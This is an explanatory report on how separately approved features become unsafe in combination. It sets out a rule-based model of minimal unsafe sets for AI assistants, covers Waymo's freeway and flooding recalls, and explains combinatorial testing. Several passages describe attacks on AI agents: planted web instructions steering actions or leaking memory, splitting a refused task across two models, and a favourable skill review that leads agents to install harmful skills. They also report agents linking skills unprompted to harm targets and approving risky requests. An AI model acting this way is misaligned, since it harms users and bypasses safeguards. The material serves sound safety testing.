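The rules link browsing to outgoing messages because a request for a web page can carry data in its address. Memory alone adds only private details to the closure, and browsing alone adds only strangers' text and outgoing messages. With both, the first round adds all three, which are the inputs to the last rule, and the second round adds the leak. A reviewer who approved memory in the spring and browsing in the summer would therefore have approved an unsafe assistant, even if each examination was sound.

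Memory and browsing form a minimal unsafe set, which is a set of features that is unsafe together but becomes safe if any one is removed. Checking whether a set is minimal takes only one closure for the whole set and one for each feature left out. In Spera's model, a configuration is unsafe exactly when it contains at least one minimal unsafe set. Once a company has the complete list of these sets, it can check any proposed configuration by seeing whether it contains one of them.

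The method also helps the planner choose the next step. Spera singles out the rules that lack exactly one input. If the missing input is a feature the company plans to add, the planner can see from the rule, before the release, what adding it would unlock.

### Thirty-two configurations

The five features (voice, memory, browsing, computer use and code execution) can each be on or off, which gives 2⁵ = 32 configurations. One has no features on, five have one, ten have two, ten have three, five have four and one has all five.

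A minimal unsafe set rules out every configuration that contains it. With n features, a set of size k rules out 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ configurations, because the other n − k features can each be on or off. Five features (memory, browsing, computer use, voice and code execution) give 32 configurations. If memory, browsing and computer use are unsafe only as a trio, because the assistant needs computer use to send anything out, they rule out four configurations and 28 remain. If memory and browsing are unsafe together even without computer use, because a page request can send data out, they rule out eight and 24 remain.

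The difference between 28 and 24 comes from one rule, which a company can change by changing the product. For example, if the company adopts the purchasing assistant's limit to approved addresses, browsing no longer provides a way to send data out, and the company regains the four configurations with memory and browsing but not computer use.

The count also depends on how honestly a company describes each feature. So far computer use has counted only as a way to send information. But an assistant that operates a user's email account can also read private messages and messages from strangers, so it has all three inputs of the leak rule without any other feature. If a company accepts that description, computer use on its own is a minimal unsafe set.

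| Sets judged unsafe | Configurations ruled out | Configurations left |
|---|---|---|
| Memory, browsing and computer use together | 4 | 28 |
| Memory and browsing together | 8 | 24 |
| Memory and browsing together; computer use alone | 20 | 12 |

Such a company might still release computer use, but only with another measure that keeps the rule from applying, such as an empty account. The example also suggests that feature names are a poor guide to which features interact. Some security rules for agents are based on the flow of data instead.

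Before writing formal rules, a reviewer can go through the ten pairs as the telephone engineers did, asking what each pair would allow that neither feature allows alone. A first pass might look like this.

| Pair | What the two could allow together |
|---|---|
| Voice and memory | Storing what bystanders say near the microphone |
| Voice and browsing | Sending a bystander's words to a website as a search |
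| Voice and computer use | Letting someone else's voice start an action in the user's accounts |
| Voice and code execution | Nothing obvious |
| Memory and browsing | Sending stored details out in a page request, or storing a false "fact" from a web page |
| Memory and computer use | Putting stored details into forms and messages |
| Memory and code execution | Searching stored details by program, without sending them out if the sandbox has no network |
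| Browsing and computer use | Letting a stranger's page steer actions in the user's accounts |
| Browsing and code execution | Running a program that a stranger's page suggested |
| Computer use and code execution | Uploading a file that the assistant's own program wrote |

Road conditions multiply in the same way, so the number of combinations alone doesn't distinguish robotaxis from AI assistants. Four yes-or-no conditions, such as rain, night, freeways and airports, give 16 configurations, including six pairs and four triples. A domain with several speed limits and grades of rain has many more.

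A reviewer would fill in the table differently for road conditions and AI features. For rain and freeways, the entry is "longer braking distance", and for rain and night it is "shorter view of the road". The entries for AI features describe new actions, although combining road conditions occasionally makes something new possible too. For example, a car that breaks down on a bridge can reach a safe place if the bridge has a shoulder, and a missing shoulder causes no trouble until a car breaks down, but the two together can leave the car with nowhere safe to stop.

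### How much the theory can do

Spera reports some evidence that joint dependencies are common in practice. In 383 of 900 records (42.6%) of AI systems completing tasks with several tools, at least one step needed two or more earlier capabilities at once. The records came from two public collections, and the share was 47.4% in ToolBench and 36.5% in TaskBench.

These are dependencies between parts of a task, like the price comparison that needs both flights and hotels, and none is dangerous in itself. The figure shows that rules with several inputs are common, but not how often they lead to something forbidden. Spera also designed the rule used to identify the dependencies. Two people checked a tenth of the ToolBench records by hand and agreed well with each other, and TaskBench came with its own labels, but a planned repetition on two further collections had not been done when the work appeared.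 Spera works for a company, Minerva CQ, and according to a notice on the first page, a provisional patent covers the methods. This commercial interest in the framework makes an independent repetition more important.

Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is old. Logicians worked out how to compute with rules of the form "if all of these, then that" in the 1970s, and security researchers have long studied how an intruder can combine harmless permissions into a harmful one. A follow-up paper, *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026), shows that the framework is equivalent to the simplest form of Datalog, an established rule language for databases. Algorithms for the framework therefore already exist, including ones that update the result after a single rule changes without starting again.

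The theorem settles little by itself. One counterexample refutes a company's claim that its product must be safe because it approved every feature separately. But the counterexample works because its author wrote down that u₁ and u₂ produce f. Whether memory and browsing produce a leak is a fact about a particular product, and the calculation includes it only if someone has thought of it. If nobody writes the rule about page requests, the method will classify memory and browsing as safe together.

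For conventional software, programs can help find the rules for combining features. Khoshmanesh and colleagues note that written limits on combining features are often incomplete, out of date or missing. They built one tool that learns from such limits and another that instead traces how data move between features in the source code. Across three families of products with 19 known unwanted interactions, the first tool predicted all 19 and the second found between 75% and 100%. They looked only at pairs of features, citing earlier studies in which most interactions involved two.

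An AI assistant is harder to trace in this way. Memory and browsing interact through the text that the model reads rather than through code, and engineers have no specification from which to deduce what the model will do with that text. Kästner and colleagues describe a system that captions photographs, using one learned model to detect objects and others to compose and rank sentences. When researchers corrected the detector's mistakes on a picture of a teddy bear, the caption got worse and mentioned a person who wasn't in the picture, which nobody could have predicted from a description of the parts. The tools around an assistant are ordinary software, though, so an engineer can establish which data each one reads and where it can send them. That supports rules about what the assistant *could* do, the kind of rule that Spera's method needs.

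The rules also make no distinction between a planted instruction that succeeds once in a thousand attempts and one that succeeds nine times in ten. Spera's model counts both as possible and leaves probabilities to future research. *Causality in Configurable Software Systems* (Dubslaff, Weis and colleagues, 2022) offers a partial answer. Its method starts with a measurement for every configuration, such as the probability of failure, and counts every configuration beyond a chosen threshold as having the bad property. An algorithm then finds the smallest combinations of settings that guarantee that property. A company could measure how often planted instructions succeed in each of the 32 configurations, call any rate above 1% unsafe, and compute which features are responsible.

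That approach reverses the order of work, since the rules are based on the test results instead of being written before testing. It is feasible with five features. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five agent components, though it measured answer quality, not safety. The results depend on the threshold. If the rate is 0.4% with browsing and 0.9% with browsing and memory, adding memory has more than doubled the risk, but both rates are below a 1% limit.

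Safeguards cause a different problem. In Spera's model, adding a capability can never make a system safer, so any part of a safe configuration must also be safe. That is reasonable for browsing or memory, but a company may also list as a feature the step where the assistant asks the user to confirm a purchase. Computer use might be safe with confirmation and unsafe without it, which the model doesn't allow. Dubslaff and colleagues can express this because their causes may include settings that are off as well as settings that are on. In their email example, the cause of strong encryption can be "encryption on and the weak Caesar cipher off". A reviewer could write a similar entry for an assistant, "computer use on and confirmation off", and would then see that switching off a feature can also be risky.

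## How road conditions have interacted in service

A planner who treats road conditions as separate steps assumes that their risks simply add up, so a car that can handle freeways and construction zones should also handle a construction zone on a freeway. That assumption failed at least twice in Waymo's service between November 2025 and November 2026, once with construction zones and once with floodwater.

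Much of the detail comes from recall filings. In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. Robotaxi recalls rarely require a garage visit. Waymo owns all its cars and usually sends them new software or restricts where they drive. Waymo also writes the filings, so the causes in them are the company's own account, not the findings of an independent investigation.

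### Freeways and construction zones

The first construction-zone entries that Waymo reported happened in Phoenix, five months after it opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. On 11 April 2026 one car drove past ramp-closure signs into a construction zone, and on 19 April there were five more such events, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). These were planned closures, so in principle Waymo could have marked them on its maps beforehand. Its Field Safety Committee began meeting about the events on 20 April and restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars detected and responded to closures.

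On 18 May seven Waymos entered freeway lanes under construction in the Bay Area, this time by driving between the cones. The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day. One passenger, Elliot Slade, described a ride that month in which his car passed construction signs and lights and then sped up. Police chased the car, which turned off into a residential neighbourhood, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

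Waymo then paused freeway rides in all four markets that had them, which by then included Miami, but kept its street service running. It wanted to improve how its software handled both construction zones and flooded roads, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety*.

On 8 June Waymo's Safety Board decided to recall 3,871 vehicles, all with the fifth-generation driving system and all capable of driving on freeways without a driver. The stated defect was that a car might enter a freeway construction zone and drive through it at speed. Waymo said this could happen because the car was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", because it failed to recognise the zone, or both.

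The filing that NHTSA received on 17 June described the remedy only as software improvements and additional operational protocols. According to the amended filing of 2 July, the new software recognises freeway construction zones better, gives them more weight relative to other freeway hazards, and slows the car when it may be inside one. It also improves the car's response to emergency vehicles, but the filing mentions this only for cars that detect they may be in a construction zone. Waymo also changed how it identifies planned closures and enabled its remote staff to do more for a car that has entered one.

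By 29 June every Waymo capable of driverless operation had the new software. According to the filing, Waymos first returned to freeways on 25 June, but *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported the return on 29 July. The filing does not specify whether the June trips carried members of the public. If they did not, that may explain the gap.

In September Waymo added freeways in Austin. Its cars had eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, according to recall documents described in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). California's DMV singled out 5 November, when three Waymos drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo came upon Highway Patrol cars running a traffic break, a rolling roadblock that slows the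 traffic behind it. The Waymo tried to pass them and briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked its way.

Also on 6 November, Waymo narrowed its approved scope of operation so that its cars would encounter fewer closed freeway lanes. Three days later, three Waymos drove into lanes closed off with cones, according to a Reuters report in Boursorama's *Waymo explique que ce rappel fait suite à 11 nouveaux incidents*.

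On 11 November the DMV changed Waymo's permit to bar driverless operation and testing on all California freeways. It called the company's freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars kept entering zones where people were working, and noted that the November incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action over similar ones in May. Kelety reports that Waymo stopped commercial freeway rides the same day in every market that had them, although the order applied only in California. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* counts five such markets among the 15 metropolitan areas where Waymo runs driverless rides. Waymo continued testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

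Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Each covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet. One concerns closed freeway lanes and the other concerns people directing traffic by hand at intersections. The hand-signal recall followed a collision on 8 May, in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions but the officer was then temporarily obstructed. Waymo had finished the update for hand signals by 6 November. On 30 November it still had no final remedy for closed lanes, and its driverless cars remained off the freeways.

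### Why the combination failed

Waymo said in May that its cars navigated more than 10,000 construction zones a day, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. At that rate, they would have made about 380,000 passages between 11 April and 18 May. The June filing lists 13 entries in that period, about one for every 29,000 passages.

That figure combines streets and freeways, though. If, hypothetically, one passage in a hundred was on a freeway, the 13 entries would come from 3,800 passages, or about one in 290. The rate could be worse, because the filing also mentions "other events" without counting them. So the robotaxis could have had a good record in construction zones overall but a poor one in those on freeways.

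The two rules in the recall conflicted much as call waiting and call forwarding do. On a freeway, the car has to keep clear of hazards such as fast traffic in the next lane, and near a construction zone it has to stay out of the closed lane. It can't always do both, and Waymo's software sometimes prioritized the wrong rule. The June remedy included changing the order of priority.

It is unclear how much of the problem this explains, because Waymo's "and/or" wording doesn't distinguish cars that misjudged a construction zone from cars that never recognised one. Failing to recognise cones may not be an interaction. If the car would also have missed them on a side street, the freeway only made the mistake more dangerous.

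Higher speeds also make remote help less effective. A Waymo can ask remote staff for help when it can't work out a situation, but Andrew Hawkins, transportation editor of the Verge, pointed out in KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026) that the delay matters much more on a highway. In two seconds a car covers about 22 metres at 25 mph and 63 metres at 70 mph. Help that would arrive in time on a side street may reach a car on a freeway after it has passed the first cones.

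Construction also brings people on foot to freeways, which normally have almost none. City streets have pedestrians, but the cars there are slower. In a freeway construction zone, workers stand near cars that may be doing 65 mph, with nearly seven times the kinetic energy they would have at 25 mph.

Before November, Waymo repeatedly tried to keep driving on freeways while dealing with lane closures separately. After its April measures in Phoenix, cars entered closed lanes in the Bay Area by a different route. Eight more incidents followed in the autumn, after the June software, and the narrower scope of 6 November failed within three days. The map shows where the freeways are, but a crew can close a lane overnight, so a company may not be able to enforce a step defined as "freeways without closed lanes". Waymo's domain statement to California also has no row for construction zones.

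The police traffic break fits this explanation less well. Reports of the incident don't mention a construction zone, so the June improvement in responding to emergency vehicles may not have applied. A traffic break is better described as an unlisted condition. Police use the manoeuvre on freeways, and a car would rarely encounter it in years of city driving.

### Deep water on faster roads

The flooding recall began with an incident on 20 April 2026, when an empty Waymo reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The system detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed the car and kept going. The defect, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), is that on higher-speed roads a Waymo may slow but not stop when it detects a lane that may be impassable because of flooding. A car that drives into deep water can lose control. The recall covered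 3,791 vehicles with the fifth- and sixth-generation systems.

In this case the sensors detected the water, but the car responded wrongly. The filing limits the defect to higher-speed roads, so Waymo's cars presumably responded better to water on slow ones, but the filing doesn't explain the difference. One possible reason is that stopping in a fast lane risks a collision from behind, so the software may need to be more certain before it stops there. If so, the car had conflicting reasons to stop and to keep going, as it did with construction zones on freeways, and it made the wrong choice.

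As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes from the day of the incident to keep its cars off faster roads when those roads had an elevated risk of flooding. The cars could still drive in ordinary rain, and on fast roads in dry weather. A planner would want to treat any compounding interaction this way, because doing so excludes the dangerous combination but still allows each condition separately.

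It didn't solve the problem. On 11 May NHTSA wrote to Waymo asking it to describe the final remedy, which the company was still developing. Later that month Waymo paused service in Atlanta after several of its cars ran into floodwater and one needed recovery. It also paused service in Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets.

Rainfall is a poor measure of flooding. A limit such as 2.5 mm an hour applies to current rainfall, but the depth of water in an underpass depends on hours of earlier rain, the slope of the road and the state of the drains, and the water can remain after the rain stops. A car can therefore be within its limits for rain and road type and still meet water it can't cross. The press reports on Atlanta don't include the speed limits of the flooded streets. If those limits were low, the interaction between speed and water was only part of the problem, and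 Waymo's cars also handled floods badly at low speeds.

### School buses, a power cut, fireworks and snow

Some surprises in service came from an interaction between two parts of the software rather than between two road conditions. In autumn 2025 some Waymos stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing, then drove on before the lights had gone off. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to an existing feature that kept cars from getting in the way of priority vehicles, including school buses, and a software release of 20 August 2025 that changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. After the release, the software sometimes treated a waiting Waymo as blocking the bus and moved it off to clear the way.

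The two parts of the software did not cause this behaviour until the release combined them. The BMW experts had likewise not known about hidden dependencies of this kind in their own cars. Waymo updated its cars between 5 and 17 November 2025 and recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. A year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the reported violations came after Waymo said it had installed the remedy. The interaction described in the filing may therefore be only part of the explanation.

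CBS News also mentions that Waymos shut down during a power cut in San Francisco and disrupted traffic during the city's Fourth of July fireworks. The power cut was mainly an unlisted condition, since the domain statement covers roads, speeds, hours and weather but not whether traffic lights are working. The shutdown could also have involved an interaction between cars. One broken traffic light affects a few vehicles at a time, but a power cut darkens many lights at once. If every car asked remote staff for help at the same time, a team that could easily handle each request might not keep up.

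The fireworks look more like a combination of place and date. Waymo's approval covers all hours, but on the evening of a public celebration a street may have closures, crowds and police directing traffic that it would not have on an ordinary evening. Too little is known about what the cars did there to tell whether these conditions compounded. A company can at least anticipate a celebration and keep its cars away from the area that evening.

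Waymo had not yet committed to driving in snow in Denver when it opened there. The company has tested in Novi, Michigan, and in Buffalo, and its cars are designed to come to a safe stop when conditions deteriorate, according to TNW. The 30-year normal snowfall at Denver's airport is 47 inches, lower than the commonly quoted average for the city. Waymo's Denver service uses city streets, so driving in snow there would not by itself mean driving in snow on freeways. It could still affect how a car reaches a minimal risk condition, or safe stop, because snow can cover the kerb, the lane markings and the place where the car would pull over.

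### Crash data by road, light and weather

Incidents can show that conditions interact, but measuring how strongly requires crash rates for each condition and each combination. Abdel-Aty and Ding's *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (*Nature Communications*, 2024) was an early attempt to separate conditions. It compared 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automated driving or driver-assistance systems with 35,113 crashes of human-driven vehicles. In most comparable situations, crashes were less likely with automated driving systems than with human drivers, but they were 5.25 times as likely at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times as likely in turns.

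Those results cover vehicles and software from before Waymo's public freeway service, so they are mostly of historical interest. The study compared crashes with other crashes and did not account for the miles each kind of vehicle drove at dusk, which makes its ratios hard to read as risk per mile. Neither figure applies to turns at dusk, the combination a planner would want to know about.

Waymo now has far more data, from more than 270 million miles driven without a human driver through June 2026. *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban* (Sataua, 2026) reports that, by the company's own analysis, its cars were in 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers, 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse, and 93% fewer injury-causing crashes involving pedestrians. These figures combine all conditions, with no separate rates for freeways,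 night or rain.

An overall figure can hide a weak condition almost completely. Suppose that human drivers covering the same trips would have had 2% of their injury crashes on freeways, and that Waymo's cars were no safer than humans there. A reduction of about 84% on streets would still produce 82% overall:

0.98 × 0.163 + 0.02 × 1 ≈ 0.18

The 2% is invented, but a small share is plausible because the public could ride on freeways for only about six months of the period, and only in some of Waymo's cities.

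Splitting the data solves this problem but leaves few crashes in each combination, as with the rainy nights. If a company recorded four injury crashes on wet freeways, a 95% confidence interval for the expected number would run from about one to ten.

Crash rates would not have revealed the closed-lane problem, because none of the 11 incidents reported that autumn led to a collision. That record is only limited evidence that such entries are safe. Even if the 11 incidents were independent, a collision risk of nearly one in four per entry would still produce no collisions about 5% of the time (0.76¹¹ ≈ 0.05). Several of the cars entered on the same day, so the evidence is weaker than 11 independent incidents would provide.

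Bryan Reimer, a research scientist at MIT, raised a different objection with Sataua. Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so miles from earlier years partly reflect a system that no longer runs. The trend does seem favourable. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reported from federal data that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, although the number of accidents in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added cars. But the average could fall even if the system had a new weakness in one combination of conditions.

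### Taking one condition away

The recalls are good evidence against treating road conditions as independent, but weaker evidence against adding them in stages, because the kind of harm hardly changed. In each case a car went where it shouldn't have, moved when it should have waited, or stopped where it blocked others. A reviewer could have listed "enters a closed lane" as a hazard before the first freeway ride, but could not have known without testing how often it would happen. Workers on foot made each occurrence more serious.

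Waymo could also suspend freeway rides without shutting down the rest of its service. In November it continued to provide more than half a million trips a week on city streets. Without freeways, some trips would become longer and perhaps more expensive, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*.

Other conditions are harder to remove from a service. Waymo could not reliably identify the flooded streets in Atlanta, so it paused service in the whole city. It could avoid school buses only by not driving when they are on the road, so it had to repair the software instead. A company can easily withdraw from a single condition only if it can locate that condition in advance, on a map or in a forecast.

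Waymo also sent the June remedy to every vehicle capable of driverless operation, including those in cities without freeway service, so it would have to retest even a good freeway fix on ordinary streets.

The DMV withdrew only Waymo's permission to drive on freeways. To regain it, Waymo has to show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road, so the evidence must cover combinations of conditions.

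## Testing AI features in combination

A tester who compares features on paper gets a list of things that might go wrong, but still has to find out which of them happen and how often. AI assistants are easier to test than robotaxis in one respect, because a software company can switch on memory and browsing together at any time, while a robotaxi company testing its cars in a construction zone on a wet freeway has to wait for one, build one or simulate one. The difficulty for the software company is the number of configurations and the number of runs each one needs.

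### How the configurations multiply

Suppose a company releases voice, memory, browsing, computer use and code execution in that order, and users can switch each one on or off. Before the first release there is one configuration, the plain chatbot. Voice adds one more, and memory adds two, because it can be on with or without voice. Browsing adds four, computer use eight and code execution sixteen. The total doubles with each release, so the fifth feature adds half of the 32 configurations, whichever feature it is.

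ChatGPT's users can turn memory off, so configurations with and without it are in use at the same time. A company could avoid most of the testing of combinations by never letting anyone switch a feature off, because each step would then add only one configuration.

Each configuration also needs many runs. If a tester runs ten scenarios, such as a supplier's web page with planted instructions, 300 times each, she needs 3,000 runs for one configuration and 96,000 for all 32. With ten features, she would need about three million runs.

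### How many variables a failure needs

Testers of ordinary software have had this problem for decades, and their usual solution depends on a finding about how software fails. In 1999, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began studying how many variables have to take particular values for a failure to appear. If a program fails only when pressure is below 10 and volume is above 300, two variables are involved. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010) collects the results for several kinds of software. The table gives the share of failures that involved no more than the stated number of variables.

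| Variables | Medical devices | Web browser | Web server | NASA database | Network security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 66% | 29% | 42% | 68% | 17% |
| Up to two | 97% | 76% | 70% | 93% | 62% |
| Up to three | 99% | 95% | 89% | 98% | 87% |
| Up to four | 100% | 97% | 96% | 100% | 98% |

No failure in these studies involved more than six variables, so NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* describes a set of tests that covers all combinations of four to six variables as "effectively exhaustive", within reason. Testing only pairs of variables takes fewer tests, but Kuhn and colleagues warn that it may miss 10% to 40% of bugs or more, and they do not consider it sufficient for mission-critical software.

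One possible reason for the pattern is that most branches, the points in a program that determine what it does next, depend on very few variables. Of 7,685 branch conditions in the software of five airborne systems, 74% used one variable and another 20% used two.

That explanation is less reassuring for AI features, because memory and browsing meet in the text the model reads rather than at a branch in a program. *TestifAI* (2026), a paper on testing deep learning systems, notes that researchers in that field have used combinatorial testing to produce varied inputs rather than to predict how interactions change a model's behaviour. For AI features, then, the rule that few variables matter is an assumption.

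The number of variables also depends on how the tester divides the system. The rule for the leak described earlier has three inputs, but browsing supplies two of them, so the failure involves only two features.

### Six configurations that cover every pair

A covering array is a list of tests in which every combination of settings for a chosen number of features appears at least once. The five features form ten pairs, and each pair has four possible settings (both off, both on, or either one on without the other). That makes 40 pair settings, the number NIST gives for five on/off parameters. Each configuration sets all five features, so it covers ten of the 40.

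Four configurations might therefore seem enough, but the overlaps prevent it. Dwyer and Stevens (2022), in *Covering arrays*, part of the documentation for the mathematics program Sage, give a formula for the number of on/off features k whose pairs N configurations can cover:

k = C(N − 1, ⌈N/2⌉)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and the brackets mean rounding up. Four configurations cover three features, five cover four, and six cover ten. A company with five features needs six configurations, and these will do:

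| Configuration | Voice | Memory | Browsing | Computer use | Code execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | off | off | off |
| 2 | on | on | on | on | on |
| 3 | on | on | off | off | off |
| 4 | off | off | off | on | on |
| 5 | on | off | on | on | off |
| 6 | off | on | on | off | on |

The table covers every on/off combination of each pair of features. Each feature is on in exactly three of configurations 2 to 6, and no two features are on in the same three. Any two sets of three out of five overlap, so every pair is on together in at least one configuration. Since the sets differ, each feature is also on in at least one configuration where the other is off. In configuration 1, every feature is off.

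It matters which feature goes in which column. Voice and code execution are on together only in configuration 2, where every other feature is on too. That is acceptable because the earlier review of the pairs found nothing obvious that those two could do together. Memory and computer use are also on together only in configuration 2, so a tester worried about that pair might add a seventh configuration with only those two on.

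Six configurations can cover ten on/off settings, which leaves room for five more settings without another configuration. One useful addition is whether the assistant asks the user to confirm a purchase. If confirmation is on in configurations 2, 3 and 4 and off in the others, configuration 5 tests computer use without confirmation, and the list still covers every pair.

With 300 runs for each of ten scenarios, testing the six configurations takes 18,000 runs, compared with 96,000 for all 32. The saving grows quickly with the size of the system. Kuhn and colleagues describe a panel of 34 switches with 17 billion possible settings, where 33 tests cover every combination of settings for any three switches. With five features, a company that can run and score its tests cheaply might as well test all 32 configurations, as *More Is Not Always Better* did with five agent components.

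### What the six configurations miss

Five features form ten groups of three, and each group has eight on/off settings, so a full test of triples must cover 80 settings. The six configurations cover 56 of them and miss, for example, browsing and computer use both on with voice off. Ten well-chosen configurations cover all 80, and the 16 configurations with an even number of features on cover every setting of every group of four.

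A failure in one of the six configurations also does not show which features caused it. If the assistant leaks private details in configuration 6, the cause could be memory, browsing, or code execution alone, any two of them together, or all three. The tester has to switch off one feature at a time and rerun the scenario, which is the same check that identifies a minimal unsafe set.

AI features are harder to test in combination because an assistant may not use a feature that is turned on. In ordinary software, a setting usually applies to the whole run. But an assistant with both browsing and code execution may answer a question with a short program and never open a web page, so the run doesn't test browsing. Testers need scenarios that call for both features, and they should count only the runs in which the assistant used both.

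Failures can also depend on the order of events. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of a device that fails only if another device is already connected, and they extend covering arrays to sequences of events. Two tests, one running the events in any order and the other in reverse, cover both orders of every pair. With four events, six tests cover every order of any three, while covering every full sequence takes 24. An AI assistant that reads a stranger's web page and then opens the user's email may carry the stranger's instructions into the inbox. If it finishes with the email first, the instructions come too late to affect it. Memory lengthens the sequence, since a stored falsehood could affect a purchase months later, which a ten-minute test session would not show.

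The tester must also know the right answer for every run. This is called the oracle problem, and Kuhn and colleagues consider it the most glaring difficulty in combinatorial testing, because 1,000 tests are of little help if the tester can't tell what the program should have done. With an agent, checking what changed is often easier than judging what the model wrote. The tester can check whether a file left the machine or a message reached the outbox.

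Random variation in the model's behavior adds the most to the amount of testing. The same model may follow a planted instruction in one run and ignore it in the next, so a single pass proves very little. If the true failure rate is 1%, a tester who runs a scenario 100 times has a 37% chance of seeing no failures. She needs about 300 runs without a failure before she can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. Comparing two low rates takes far more runs. She would need about 4,000 runs of each configuration to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 0.4% failure rate with browsing from a 0.9% rate with browsing and memory. A covering array reduces the number of configurations but not the number of runs each one needs.

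### Two safe models and one unsafe result

Early experiments combined whole models. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, tested 300 requests for working code with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, never produced such code because it refused. Meta's Llama 2 70B would attempt the task but was not capable enough, and succeeded at most 3.3% of the time. When the researchers divided the work between the two models, 42.7% of attempts succeeded, although Opus never had to produce anything harmful.

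This was the largest increase in the experiment. Mixtral 8x7B, a model from the French company Mistral, already succeeded in 25.3% of cases alone and reached 31.3% with help from Opus. The figures are imprecise because Claude wrote the requests and GPT-4 judged the results. All these models are also now several generations old.

The finding still limits what testing configurations can establish. A company can test all 32 configurations of its own assistant, but none of them includes a weaker model from another company.

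### Agent skills that passed on their own

Studies from 2026 examine combinations of skills within one agent. A skill is a package of instructions, reference material and sometimes scripts that an agent uses for one type of task. Users install skills from public registries, often several at a time. Skills are narrower than the five features, but they raise the same question of whether approving each one separately amounts to approving the set.

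*Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (Xie, Du and colleagues, 2026) introduces a set of tests called SCR-Bench. One part has 150 cases, each pairing a skill that can only look things up, such as which accounts or devices exist, with one that can change something. The agent fails if it uses the second skill to harm a target that the first one found. Xie and colleagues ran each case on nine models five times, with neither skill, with each skill alone and with both.

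On average, the agents failed in 0% of runs with neither skill, 0% with only the look-up skill, 1.4% with only the changing skill, and 33.6% with both. When the agents had both skills, their instructions never told them to link the two. Telling them to do so raised the average only to 35.9%, so some models were linking the skills unprompted.

The near-zero results for single skills are less informative than they seem, because a run counts as a failure only if one skill finds a target and the other acts on it. An agent with only one of the two can hardly meet that definition. The differences between models are more informative, since all nine had the same skills available. With both skills, Claude Opus 4.5 failed in none of its runs and DeepSeek-V4 in 91.5%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 failed in 4.4% and its successor GPT-5.5 in 48.1%. A company that had tested this pair on GPT-5.4 and then upgraded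 to GPT-5.5 would have seen the failure rate rise more than tenfold without adding any feature.

Another part of SCR-Bench tests whether a favourable review from one skill affects what an agent does next. The agent is asked to install a harmful skill, either with no comment or after a security-themed skill has produced a favourable review. Each model had 401 trials in each condition. The table shows the percentage of runs that ended in harm in both experiments, for the five models that took part in both.

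| Model | Changing skill alone | Both skills | Harmful installation, no review | Harmful installation, favourable review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 25.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 96.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1.3 | 30.0 | 5.5 | 97.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.7 | 75.5 | 0.0 | 100.0 |

Opus 4.5 had the best result in the experiment with two linked skills but tied for the worst in the one with reviews. A tester can therefore infer little about one kind of combination from a good result on another, even for the same model. This is a serious problem for a plan that samples a few scenarios per configuration.

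The last part of SCR-Bench resembles a compounding interaction because the risk was already present and then increased. Xie and colleagues gave agents 118 risky requests for approval in areas such as finance and privacy. On average, ten models approved 15.7% of the requests when the conversation contained unrelated material, 27.0% when it contained ordinary material related to the request, and 34.0% when it contained advice that sounded like an authorisation but wasn't one. The effect varied between models, and GPT-5.4 approved slightly fewer risky requests when it saw the extra material. Memory can also put related material into a conversation, so a tester might expect it to have a similar effect, although the experiment did not include memory.

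### Scanning a whole registry

Xie and colleagues designed their pairs to be dangerous, so their rates do not show how common dangerous pairs are. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied that question in *When Safe Skills Collide* with a tool called SkillReact, which applies the idea behind Spera's framework to real skills. They downloaded 1,520 skills from the public registry ClawHub and had a program label each skill with up to eight abilities, such as reading files, sending data over the network or starting other programs. They also listed ten forbidden combinations of abilities, such as reading files and sending data out, which together make it possible to steal files.

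More than half of the skills (869) had a forbidden combination on their own. The 651 that passed form 211,575 pairs. The program flagged 47,075 of these pairs (22%) because the two skills together had a forbidden combination that neither had alone.

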